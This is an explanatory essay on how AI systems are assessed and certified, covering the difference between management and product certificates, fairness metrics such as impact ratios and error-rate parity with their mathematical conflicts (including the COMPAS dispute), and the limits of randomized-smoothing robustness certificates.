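# Certifying AI systems by numbers, and the harms that fairness and robustness scores miss

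## How does a measurement become a certificate?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly sell and defend them with scores, such as the rates at which a hiring tool recommends women and men, the share of altered images that a classifier still gets right, or a result on a public benchmark. Assessors turn some of these scores into certificates, which buyers and regulators treat as evidence that a system is fair or safe. Yet every score on a system's record can be accurate while the system harms people in ways that none of the scores measures. This can happen without anyone lying, through the ordinary steps that lead from a measurement to a certificate.

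### Who assesses, and against what

The vocabulary of certification is older than AI and comes from the testing of manufactured goods. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020), which sets the field's terms, defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that something meets specified requirements, and a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". So a harm that nobody stated in the requirements cannot make a system fail the assessment.

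When a company tests its own system, the test is a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, and the statement the company then issues is a declaration. The assessment is still first-party if a consultant does the work under the company's control. An employer that tries out a hiring tool before buying it is a second party, because it has an interest in using the tool. Only a third party, which is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the system, can issue a certification.

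A certificate requires more than an audit. In an audit, the auditor gathers information and evaluates it objectively against requirements set in advance. To certify the system, someone must then review the evidence, decide whether it is sufficient, and issue a statement. Many audits end before this review, and ISO notes that even the final statement gives no legal guarantee by itself.

Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, recommend self-assessment where a faulty product does little damage, where penalties deter bad claims, or where someone can take the product off the market. A hiring tool does not fit these conditions well, because the person it harms is the applicant, who did not buy it and cannot return it.

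### The product and the organisation behind it

A certificate can cover a product, a service, a person or a whole organisation. With AI, people can easily mistake a management-system certificate, which covers how a company runs itself, for a product certificate, which covers how a system behaves. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems. Auditors check whether a company has policies, objectives and processes for its AI work, and whether it follows them. The resulting certificate does not cover the rates at which any particular tool recommends men and women.

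A certificate for how a company manages AI can look like one for its products, as with Workday, a large American vendor of personnel software. In June 2025 Workday (2025) announced an ISO 42001 "accreditation" for its AI governance programme and presented it as "fostering trust in its products and services". (Strictly, accreditation is what certifiers receive from bodies that check their competence.) A Workday blog post described the credential more exactly, as covering the company's overall governance programme. In July ISO (2025) published rules requiring certifiers to state on every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A vendor who wants a mark on a product needs a separate product scheme, though the management certificate can count towards it. Certifiers have long enforced the same distinction in other industries. According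 to BSI's *Management System Standard Certification*, clients may put the British certifier's mark on websites, vehicles and business cards, but never on products.

A management certificate is no less useful than a certificate for the tool itself. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that auditors must examine how developers build a system, because tampering with the training data can leave no visible trace in the finished model. They compare AI with medicines and nuclear power, where inspecting the end product alone cannot establish that it is safe. Buyers go wrong only when they treat a management certificate, which is evidence about the organisation, as evidence about the tool.

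### From a concern to a certificate

Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature compares a résumé with a job posting. Job applicants are suing the company over it and two other features, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. Workday says it made none of the decisions they challenge. A hearing on whether the applicants may sue as a class is due in March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

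Suppose a certifier took on a feature of this kind. The work would run from a concern to a concept, then to a metric, test data, a threshold, a report, a certificate, and finally a reader who relies on it. (The applicant figures below are hypothetical.)

The concern is unfair treatment, which means different things to different applicants. Some think the tool marks down older people. Others object that nobody tells them why they failed, that no human read their application, or that a gap in employment after an illness counts against them. An auditor cannot test all of this at once, so they settle on one concept, such as equal outcomes for women and men. A test of that concept does not cover the lack of explanation, the lack of human review, or any arbitrary rule that rejects women and men at the same rate.

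The auditor next applies a metric, a rule that turns observations of a system into a number. The auditor counts strong matches and finds 30 among 100 women and 36 among 100 men, which gives a ratio of 0.83. This ratio is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what one wants to know. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, by the IBM researchers Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), warns that a metric is only ever a proxy, and that people working on AI tend to confuse the number with the concept it stands for. The ratio here doesn't measure whether the women without a strong match could have done the job, or what recruiters did with the matches.

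The ratio also depends on whose applications are counted. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each customer turns on and configures the features itself. A ratio from one employer's warehouse jobs may be a poor guide to the ratio for another employer's accounting jobs. Pooling applicants from many employers gives a larger sample, but good ratios at some firms can then hide a bad one at another. The data also exclude people who didn't apply because the job posting put them off.

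A threshold is the value that separates a pass from a fail. A US rule of thumb from 1978 sets it at 0.8, so the tool passes with a ratio of 0.83. With two fewer women among the strong matches, the ratio would be 0.78 and the tool would fail. A sample of 200 people is far too small to distinguish those two results, but reducing the ratio to a pass or fail leaves out that uncertainty.

A good report can still record most of what the earlier steps left out: the choice of concept, the size of the sample, and the employers whose data the auditor used. A certificate records much less, and its reader may notice only that the tool has one. Piorkowski and colleagues compare this with opinion polls, where news organisations report that one candidate is ahead but omit that the lead is within the margin of error. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, which a standard covering only the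 cord cannot make electrically safe. A pot with a dangerous heating element could still properly receive that certificate, and the buyer would have to know which parts the assessor had examined to see the problem.

Certificates can also become outdated. A customer may change the settings, or the vendor may retrain the model, and the ratio of 0.83 then describes the tool as it was before the change. Conformity assessment can address this through surveillance, which means periodically repeating the original checks, but only if the scheme provides for it.

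### Why people want the number anyway

A job applicant cannot practically check whether an opaque language model treats people fairly, and an employer that buys one off the shelf often cannot check much better. In *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, Freiberger and Buchmann (2024) see certification as a way to reduce this imbalance of information between those who build a system and those who use it or are affected by it.

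Numbers suit that purpose because they allow comparison. An employer choosing between two vendors can compare their ratios, but can hardly do the same with two long essays on responsible design. Piorkowski and colleagues add that a good metric should give the same value no matter who measures it, as long as the system has not changed. They give the example of refrigerators, for which US law sets a maximum energy use in kilowatt-hours per year. A manufacturer knows in advance what it must achieve, and an inspector who likes the manufacturer cannot approve a model that uses too much energy. With a requirement such as "the system shall be fair", a lenient assessor and a strict one can reach opposite verdicts on the same tool and both defend them. Regulators and regulated companies therefore share an interest in rules that name a metric and a permitted range.

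How far this restrains assessors in practice depends on who picks the metric. Piorkowski and colleagues counted more than 70 measures of fairness, so an assessor who has no freedom in interpreting a score may still have plenty in choosing the metric. The IBM researchers advocate measurement but also want written, qualitative assessment, because an open-ended look at how a team works can reveal problems that fixed tests would miss. Freiberger and Buchmann reached a similar view after interviewing 14 experts, most of them practitioners in language technology, about what a fairness certificate should cover. They sorted the answers into six groups of criteria, only one of which concerns modelling and evaluation. The others cover governance, data, project planning, operation after release, and the certification process.

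### The Fairness Score of 2022

An early proposal tried to compress the whole chain into one figure. Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022), in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*, one of them an official at India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, set out a twelve-step procedure for issuing fairness certificates. The certifier picks the protected attributes, such as sex or race, names the privileged and unprivileged group in each, and sets a tolerance band. The certifier then computes several fairness metrics, some on the training data and some on the model's predictions, and combines them. For each protected attribute $i$ there is a Bias Index,

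$$BI_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(M_{ij} - M'_j\right)^2}$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the measured value of metric $j$, $M'_j$ is its ideal value (0 for a difference between groups, 1 for a ratio) and $n$ is the number of metrics. The Fairness Score combines the indexes of all $m$ attributes:

$$FS = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} BI_i^2}$$

The score is one minus a kind of average distance from perfection. The paper allows a deviation of ten per cent, so a system that scores 0.9 or above counts as fair.

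Agarwal and colleagues tried the score on seven versions of three public datasets. In one of the datasets, German Credit, a model predicts whether a person is a good or bad credit risk. They trained the model once on the original data and once after balancing the data between men and women. The table gives their results, rounded. The last row is an additional calculation that applies their formula to the three prediction metrics alone.

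| | Ideal | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: difference in good ratings, women minus men | 0 | −0.085 | 0.000 |
| Training data: ratio of good ratings, women to men | 1 | 0.882 | 1.000 |
| Predictions: gap among people who are good risks, men minus women | 0 | 0.068 | −0.089 |
| Predictions: gap among people who are bad risks, men minus women | 0 | 0.133 | 0.167 |
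| Predictions: average of the two gaps, women minus men | 0 | −0.101 | −0.039 |
| **Fairness Score** | 1 | 0.896 | 0.914 |
| Score from the predictions alone | 1 | 0.896 | 0.888 |

Balancing the data raises the model's score enough to pass. Yet among people who are bad risks, the new model rates men as good 16.7 percentage points more often than women, a wider gap than before and well outside the band. Among good risks, the model now favors women, so the two gaps partly cancel in the fifth metric, which averages them. The score rose because balancing the data makes the two training-data metrics perfect.

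The balanced model scores slightly worse than the original when judged on its predictions alone, and fails. A certifier would judge it this way if the developer withheld the training data. Under the proposal, the certifier then skips the checks on that data and notes the omission on the certificate. The same model could therefore pass or fail depending on what its developer hands over. The certifier is supposed to look at the separate metrics as well as the score, but the procedure doesn't specify which should prevail when they disagree.

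The single score also did not remove the need for judgement, even for the authors themselves. They confirm a sex bias in the original German Credit data, which scored 0.896, but find no significant sex bias in a dataset of health-insurance customers, which scored 0.888. The lower-scoring dataset received the more favourable verdict, apparently because four of its five metrics were close to ideal and only one was far off.

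The choice of attributes matters as much. For a model trained on US census data, Agarwal and colleagues looked at race, sex and marital status. Their best version scored 0.891, and race had by far the worst result of the three. If they had added a fourth attribute with a Bias Index of 0.05, the score would have risen to 0.902 and the model would have passed without treating anyone differently. In their conclusion, they ask who should decide on the protected attributes and concede that a certifier could choose the privileged and unprivileged groups to get a favourable result, but they leave the matter to later research.

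## What does a fairness index measure, and what does it leave out?

A combined score like the one Agarwal and colleagues proposed has the same gaps as the metrics it combines. Most of those metrics compare groups by either how often a system selects people or how often it is wrong about them. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and under quite ordinary conditions this is unavoidable.

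### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

To calculate the simplest index, an auditor needs only a list of applicants, their groups, and the tool's decisions. The selection rate of a group $g$ is

$$SR_g = \frac{\text{applicants in } g \text{ whom the tool selects}}{\text{all applicants in } g}$$

and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group:

$$IR_g = \frac{SR_g}{\max_h SR_h}$$

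*Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a practice that selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The impact ratio is 67/90, or 0.74. Because this is below the 0.8 threshold set by the four-fifths rule, the practice shows signs of adverse impact, which is a substantial disadvantage to a protected group, whatever the employer intended. The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal bodies adopted in 1978. It is worded cautiously in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), under which enforcement agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below the threshold as evidence of adverse impact.

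A ratio of selection rates can mislead when nearly everyone or nearly no one is selected. Suppose one employer accepts 90% of men and 75% of women. The ratio is 0.83, which passes, although the employer rejects women two and a half times as often as men. A second employer accepts 5% of men and 3.9% of women. The ratio is 0.78, which fails, although the rejection rates are 95% and 96.1%. An auditor who compared rejection rates instead would reverse both verdicts.

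The ratio ignores who could do the job, so a tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 in a large enough sample. US law has dealt with this by treating an unequal impact as the start of an inquiry. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes three steps. First, the applicant shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. If it does, the applicant can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative with less impact. A certificate with a pass mark of 0.8 covers only part of the first step.

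The same opinion has put the rule's legal future in doubt. In May 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job-discrimination law, published non-binding guidance for employers on how the existing requirements might apply to AI hiring tools (EEOC, 2023). On June 9, 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the agency that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional, because liability for unequal outcomes alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to fix their numbers. It accepted that statistics can still help to prove intentional discrimination. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has since removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC plans to rescind them too, with final action projected for November 2026 and the change taking effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review. The law firm Crowell & Moring's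 *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that employers can still face liability for disparate impact because the opinion lacks the force of law. Impact ratios also remain in use in other schemes, including New York City's, which have their own rules.

### Counting errors

An index of errors also requires the right answer for each person. Suppose a tool flags 35 of 100 criminal defendants as likely to reoffend. Of those 35, 28 later reoffend and 7 do not. In total, 40 of the 100 defendants reoffend.

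| Index | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate ($p$) | people who reoffend / everyone | 40/100 = 40% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | flagged reoffenders / all reoffenders | 28/40 = 70% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | flagged non-reoffenders / all non-reoffenders | 7/60 = 11.7% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | flagged reoffenders / everyone flagged | 28/35 = 80% |

Each of the last three can serve as a fairness test if the auditor requires it to be equal across groups. A defendant who will not reoffend cares most about equal false positive rates, because he wants the same chance as anyone else of escaping a wrongful flag. The judge needs a flag to mean the same thing whichever group the defendant belongs to, so equal predictive value matters to her. It seems reasonable to ask for both from the same tool.

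### Why the indices conflict

The numbers in the table are tied together. In a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$, the tool correctly flags $TPR \times pN$ reoffenders. For every correct flag there are $(1-PPV)/PPV$ wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the $(1-p)N$ people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times TPR$$

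Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this equation to show what happens when base rates differ. If two groups have the same predictive value and the same true positive rate, the last two factors are identical, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Here are two hypothetical groups of 1,000, with a tool whose predictive value and true positive rate are 70% in both:

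| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and carry a flag | 350 | 210 |
| All who carry a flag | 500 | 300 |
| Carry a flag but do not reoffend | 150 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = 12.9% |
| Escape a flag | 50% | 70% |

The choice of index partly determines the verdict on the tool, even when every calculation is correct. A vendor can truthfully report that a flag is equally reliable in both groups and that the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each. But it is also true, as a critic could point out, that people in group A who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in the other group. An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule to the favourable outcome, not being flagged, would find a ratio of 0.71 and fail the tool.

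The developer can close the gap in false positives only by opening another. If the tool lowers group A's false positive rate to 12.9% and keeps its predictive value at 70%, the equation puts its true positive rate in group A at 30%. It then misses 70% of group A's reoffenders, against 30% of group B's. If the tool instead keeps catching 70% of reoffenders in both groups, a flag would be right 84% of the time in group A and 70% in group B. The developer cannot raise group B's false positive rate to 30% at the same predictive value, because the tool would have to catch more reoffenders than there are.

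Chouldechova thinks that letting predictive values differ may be best in some cases, and notes that a developer could do this by setting a different cut-off score for each group. But two people with the same score may then be treated differently because of their group.

Tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no have the same problem. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, set three conditions for such tools. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that among people with a score of 0.6, about 60% reoffend. Reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should non-reoffenders.

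A little algebra shows the clash. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of people who reoffend, so the average score in a group equals its base rate $p$. Write $y$ for the average score of reoffenders and $x$ for that of everyone else. Then $py + (1-p)x = p$, which rearranges to

$$x = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-y)$$

With a base rate of 0.5 this gives $x = 1-y$, and with 0.3 it gives $x \approx 0.43(1-y)$. Both equations hold for the same $x$ and $y$ only if $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, which means perfect prediction. So a tool can meet all three conditions only when it never errs or when the groups have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three only when it is close to one of those two cases. The result holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to a panel of human judges estimating the same risks.

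### The COMPAS dispute

The theory grew out of a public argument about COMPAS, a risk tool for criminal defendants made by the company Northpointe. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk score. Northpointe replied that a high-risk score was equally predictive for both groups. Chouldechova checked both claims on ProPublica's data, which covered 6,150 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found both to be correct. Because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, a score that was equally predictive for both groups had to produce some imbalance in error rates.

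If predictive values and true positive rates had been equal for Black and white defendants, the difference in their reoffending rates would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. ProPublica reported a larger gap, "nearly twice", partly because COMPAS also gave high-risk scores to a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. Chouldechova found that the odds of a wrongful high-risk score were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

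Chouldechova also calculated how such gaps would affect sentences under a simple rule that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who will not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties equals the difference in their false positive rates times the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the penalties differ by one year, people in the hypothetical group A above who will not reoffend would serve about two months more on average than their counterparts in group B, and an audit that reported only predictive value would not show this difference.

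### Groups inside groups

All these indices depend on which groups the auditor compares. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that selects only Black men and white women. With 100 people of each kind, the results look like this:

| Selected | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
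| Total | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The impact ratio is a perfect 1 for both race and sex, yet no Black woman is selected. Real classifiers are rarely so extreme, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises follow-up experiments from 2019, which showed that common techniques for making models fairer often equalised results for each attribute separately but left substantial gaps for combinations of attributes.

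Testing every combination of attributes quickly becomes impractical as attributes are added. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide people into 1,024 groups, so a pool of 1,000 applicants would leave some groups empty. An auditor also cannot demand equal treatment for every conceivable group, because someone could always define a group after the fact as "the people this tool got wrong", and every imperfect tool would fail. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the search to groups that an auditor can describe by a reasonably simple rule over protected attributes.

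Even then, finding a badly treated subgroup is hard. The researchers proved that it is equivalent to a known machine learning problem, roughly that of training a model to predict the tool's decisions from people's protected attributes alone. No efficient method is guaranteed to solve that problem in the worst case, but developers routinely solve hard learning problems with methods that carry no guarantee, and an auditor can use the same methods. The researchers did so on a dataset about crime in American communities, with 18 protected attributes, and trained classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across a very large family of subgroups.

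Small groups remain at a disadvantage, partly by design. Kearns and colleagues weight each disparity by the subgroup's share of the population, for the good statistical reason that an auditor cannot estimate rates reliably from a handful of people. If a tool accepts half of all applicants but nobody from a subgroup that makes up 1% of them, the weighted disparity is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, which is within many tolerances.

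### When the right answer is wrong

Every index of errors treats the recorded outcome as the truth. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a case where that assumption failed. American health systems were using a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future health costs as a proxy for how ill the patient was. But less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same level of need, in part because Black patients have less access to care, so the algorithm ranked them too low for extra care.

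Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. They estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The size of the effect may differ elsewhere because they studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre, a limit that *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses.

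An ordinary fairness audit that compared predicted with actual costs could easily have cleared this algorithm. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that the cost predictions were equally good for Black and white patients. The bias came from choosing cost as the target, a problem statisticians call label bias. To find it, someone had to compare the scores with a separate measure of illness.

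Criminal justice data may have the same weakness. Chouldechova points out that a tool like COMPAS should predict reoffending, while the data record only the reoffending that the authorities detect. In the FBI figures for 2015, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend, and police catch 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The records will show base rates of 40% and 30%. The incompatibility theorem is sound, but an auditor who applies it to these recorded rates might excuse unequal false positive rates as the mathematical result of unequal base rates, when the only real difference is in policing.

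### What the conflict leaves standing

Some critics conclude that fairness metrics mostly serve the people who choose them. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* (2026), an opinion piece on a machine-learning conference's blog, argues that choosing an index is a political act, and that an auditor paid by the vendor will tend to choose one that the vendor can pass. The mathematics makes this worry reasonable. In the example of groups A and B, an auditor friendly to the vendor could report two favourable indices and omit two unfavourable ones without stating anything false.

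Measurement is still useful because it makes trade-offs visible. Judges, doctors and recruiters who use no numbers also make errors and face the same trade-offs between groups, but nobody can see which one they have made. With a tool, an auditor can calculate that matching the false positive rates means missing 70% of reoffenders in one group, and people can argue about whether that is worth it. Chouldechova, whose result critics of risk tools often cite, warns against abandoning data-driven tools and points to a large body of research in which they tend to be more accurate than professional judgement.

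How a tool is used also often narrows the choice of fairness measure. If a flag leads to a harsher penalty, people who are wrongly flagged have the most to lose, which is a reason to look at false positives. The true positive rate matters more when a flag leads to help, as in the health programme, because the main concern is then the people the tool misses. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

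Even the ICLR post would use numbers as alarms. It suggests that if one group's false positive rate is more than 20% higher than the others', nobody should deploy the system without an explicit written justification. The tool in the example would trip that alarm, since 30% is more than double 12.9%. Its vendor would then have to explain in writing why equal predictive value mattered more. That seems the right way to use the theorem. It can explain why a gap exists, but someone still has to defend the decision to accept it. A certificate that shows only a single favourable index doesn't require that defence.

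### Language models

These formulas suit a system that gives each person a yes or a no. If a language model sorts résumés into two piles, an auditor can calculate its impact ratios as for any other tool. But if the model writes a paragraph about each applicant for a recruiter to read, there is no selection rate to calculate. The auditor must first have people, or another model, rate each paragraph as favourable or unfavourable, and these ratings are another proxy with errors of their own. If the raters and the model are biased against the same dialect, the audit will miss that bias.

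Freiberger and Buchmann distinguish allocative harm, as when a résumé filter prefers men, from representational harm, as when a translation app turns neutral sentences into gender stereotypes. Selection rates cover only allocative harm. The 14 experts they interviewed had different ideas of fairness. Five described counterfactual fairness, under which the output should stay the same if the person belonged to another group. An auditor can approximate this by changing only the name on a résumé and running the model again, which requires no record of who turned out to be a good employee. Four described equal treatment of people who match on relevant factors, and six described some form of inclusiveness, which has no agreed formula.

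Nine of the 14 said that fairness depends on the use case. This is a practical obstacle for a general-purpose model, because customers put it to many uses. The equation above shows why a result from one use may not hold in another. Suppose a model flags job applications for fraud. At one company, 30% of applications from each of two groups are fraudulent. The model catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 12.9% of honest applications, so a flag is right 70% of the time in both groups. At a second company, the fraud rate is still 30% in one group but only 10% in the other. Even if the model's error rates carry over exactly, it no longer has equal predictive value, because a flag is still right 70% of the time in the first group but only 38% of the time in the second.

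## What does a robustness score or certificate guarantee?

The error rates in a fairness audit describe how a system performs on the test data. Its inputs will differ in use, for example when a camera lens gets dirty, a clinic buys a different scanner, or an applicant phrases an answer in an unusual way. A robustness score measures how well the system keeps working under such changes. Piorkowski and colleagues count robustness against deliberate manipulation among the AI risks that assessors can already measure. But the evidence for a robustness claim can be weak or very strong, depending on how the tester obtained it.

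### Tests, attacks and proofs

In the simplest case, the tester runs the system on a fixed set of disturbed inputs and counts the errors. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that read images of the retina, divides images into those of adequate quality ($Q=1$) and those of poor quality ($Q=0$). For a metric $M$ such as accuracy, the robustness score is the gap between the two:

$$\Delta = |M(Q=1) - M(Q=0)|$$

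The score is the gap between a model's accuracy on good images and its accuracy on poor ones, so it means little unless both accuracies are reported with it. A model that is correct on 90% of the good images and 80% of the poor ones has a gap of 10 points, while a model that is correct on only 60% of each has a gap of zero. The score also covers only the kinds of poor image in the dataset.

A more demanding tester searches for inputs that make the system fail. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier changes its answer. The tester sets a limit on the size of the alteration, runs a program that looks for a harmful one within that limit, and reports how many images the program failed to turn into adversarial examples. This number proves little, because a better search might have succeeded.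 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) recount in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that researchers proposed many defences that resisted the known attacks, but others then broke most of them with stronger attacks.

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a system's output stays the same for every input change up to a stated size, including changes that nobody has thought of yet. Certificates are hard to produce. In 2019, the methods that could check a neural network exactly worked only for networks of moderate size, far smaller than those people wanted to use.

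### How randomised smoothing works

Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by building a new classifier around the old one. To classify a photograph, their program adds random noise to every pixel, runs the original classifier on the noisy image, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The new "smoothed" classifier returns the most frequent answer. The strength of the noise is its standard deviation, $\sigma$, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

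Suppose that under this noise the original classifier answers "cat" with probability $p_A$ and its second most common answer, "dog", with probability $p_B$. Then the smoothed classifier is certain to answer "cat" for every image closer to the photograph than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

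The formula works because altering the photograph shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, and the shifted cloud still largely overlaps the old one. The share of "cat" answers can therefore fall only so fast. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst possible case, in which the border between "cat" and "dog" is flat and the alteration heads straight for it. With two classes, an alteration of size $d$ then lowers the share of "cat" answers to

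$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, an alteration of size 0.5 lowers the probability of "cat" from 99% to 91% at worst. At size 1.16, it could fall to 50%, and "cat" could lose its majority. The proof assumes nothing about the original classifier, so it applies to a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these two probabilities alone.

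Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a cautious lower limit for $p_A$. They then treated all other classes as one class with probability $1-p_A$. If the lower limit is one half or less, the certifier abstains. Otherwise it reports a radius, with at most a 0.1% chance that the radius is too large. Certifying each image took 110 seconds on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories.

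*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that merging all the rivals into one can waste information. If 45% of the answers are "cat" and no other class gets more than 10%, the merged version certifies nothing, because the rivals together get 55%. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the full formula gives a radius of 0.29.

The radius also depends on how much computing the certifier uses. Suppose the classifier labels every noisy copy of an image "cat". With $\sigma = 0.5$ and the same 0.1% allowance for error, the classifier gets a radius of 1.23 from 1,000 copies and 1.91 from 100,000. A buyer comparing two vendors' radii would need to know how many noisy copies each vendor tested.

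For a whole test set, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and also certifies out to a given radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5, with a classifier that labeled 67% of the images correctly when no certificate was required. Larger radii need more noise, which lowers accuracy. At a radius of 1.0, certified accuracy was 37% and accuracy without the certificate was 57%. At 3.0, the figures were 12% and 44%.

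Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but a certified radius can be valid even when the answer is wrong. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius, a score that researchers widely used to track progress. For instance, a program that labels every image "cat" is right about the cats, and no change to the image will alter its answer. Sun and colleagues also found that training methods that raised the average made models less robust on hard images. They suggest reporting the distribution of $p_A$ over the test images instead.

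A certificate of this kind applies only to the smoothed classifier. A vendor who certified that classifier but shipped the original network, to avoid running each image many times, would be selling a product without the guarantee. To save time, the smoothed classifier uses far fewer noisy copies of each image for prediction than for certification, and it abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could force many abstentions while staying within the certified radius.

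### Numerical change and meaningful change

The distance in these certificates is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a radius of 1.0 allows someone to change one pixel by 255, a hundred pixels by 25 each, or a thousand by 8 each. People do not judge images this way, which causes problems both outside the radius and inside it.

Many harmless changes fall outside the certified radius. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Brightening every value by 1% of the scale moves the image a distance of 3.9, more than three times the radius of 1.16 in the example, though hardly anyone would notice. The classifier may well classify the brighter image correctly, but the certificate does not cover it. Fog or a dirty lens would move the image much further.

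Researchers have partly addressed this by certifying other kinds of change. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions of smoothing that allow larger changes in some directions than in others. Other certificates now cover rotations and similar transformations. Each certificate still covers only the changes specified in advance.

The right answer may change within the certified radius. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Other researchers had built a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87%, meaning that for 87% of the test digits, its answer was correct and guaranteed to stay the same if every pixel changed by up to 0.4, or two fifths of the way from black to white.

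Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that takes a digit, finds a similar-looking example of a different digit, and moves the first towards the second within that limit. They made 100 such images and asked 40 people to read a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. The classifier gave the original label for 96% of the altered images, roughly as its certificate guaranteed. But people read many of those images as a different digit, and the classifier's label matched theirs on only 63%. When one of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand, the classifier's label matched people's on only 12%. The proof behind the certificate was correct, but it guaranteed only that the answer would stay the same, and for many of these images the answer should have changed.

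Training for robustness made networks more likely to miss changes that altered how people read an image. When changes of up to 0.3 per pixel led people to read an image differently, an undefended network matched the new reading 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist changes of that size never matched it. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but did not remove it.

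Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance that perfectly follows human judgement, rather than one computed from pixel values, would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a distance could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled example.

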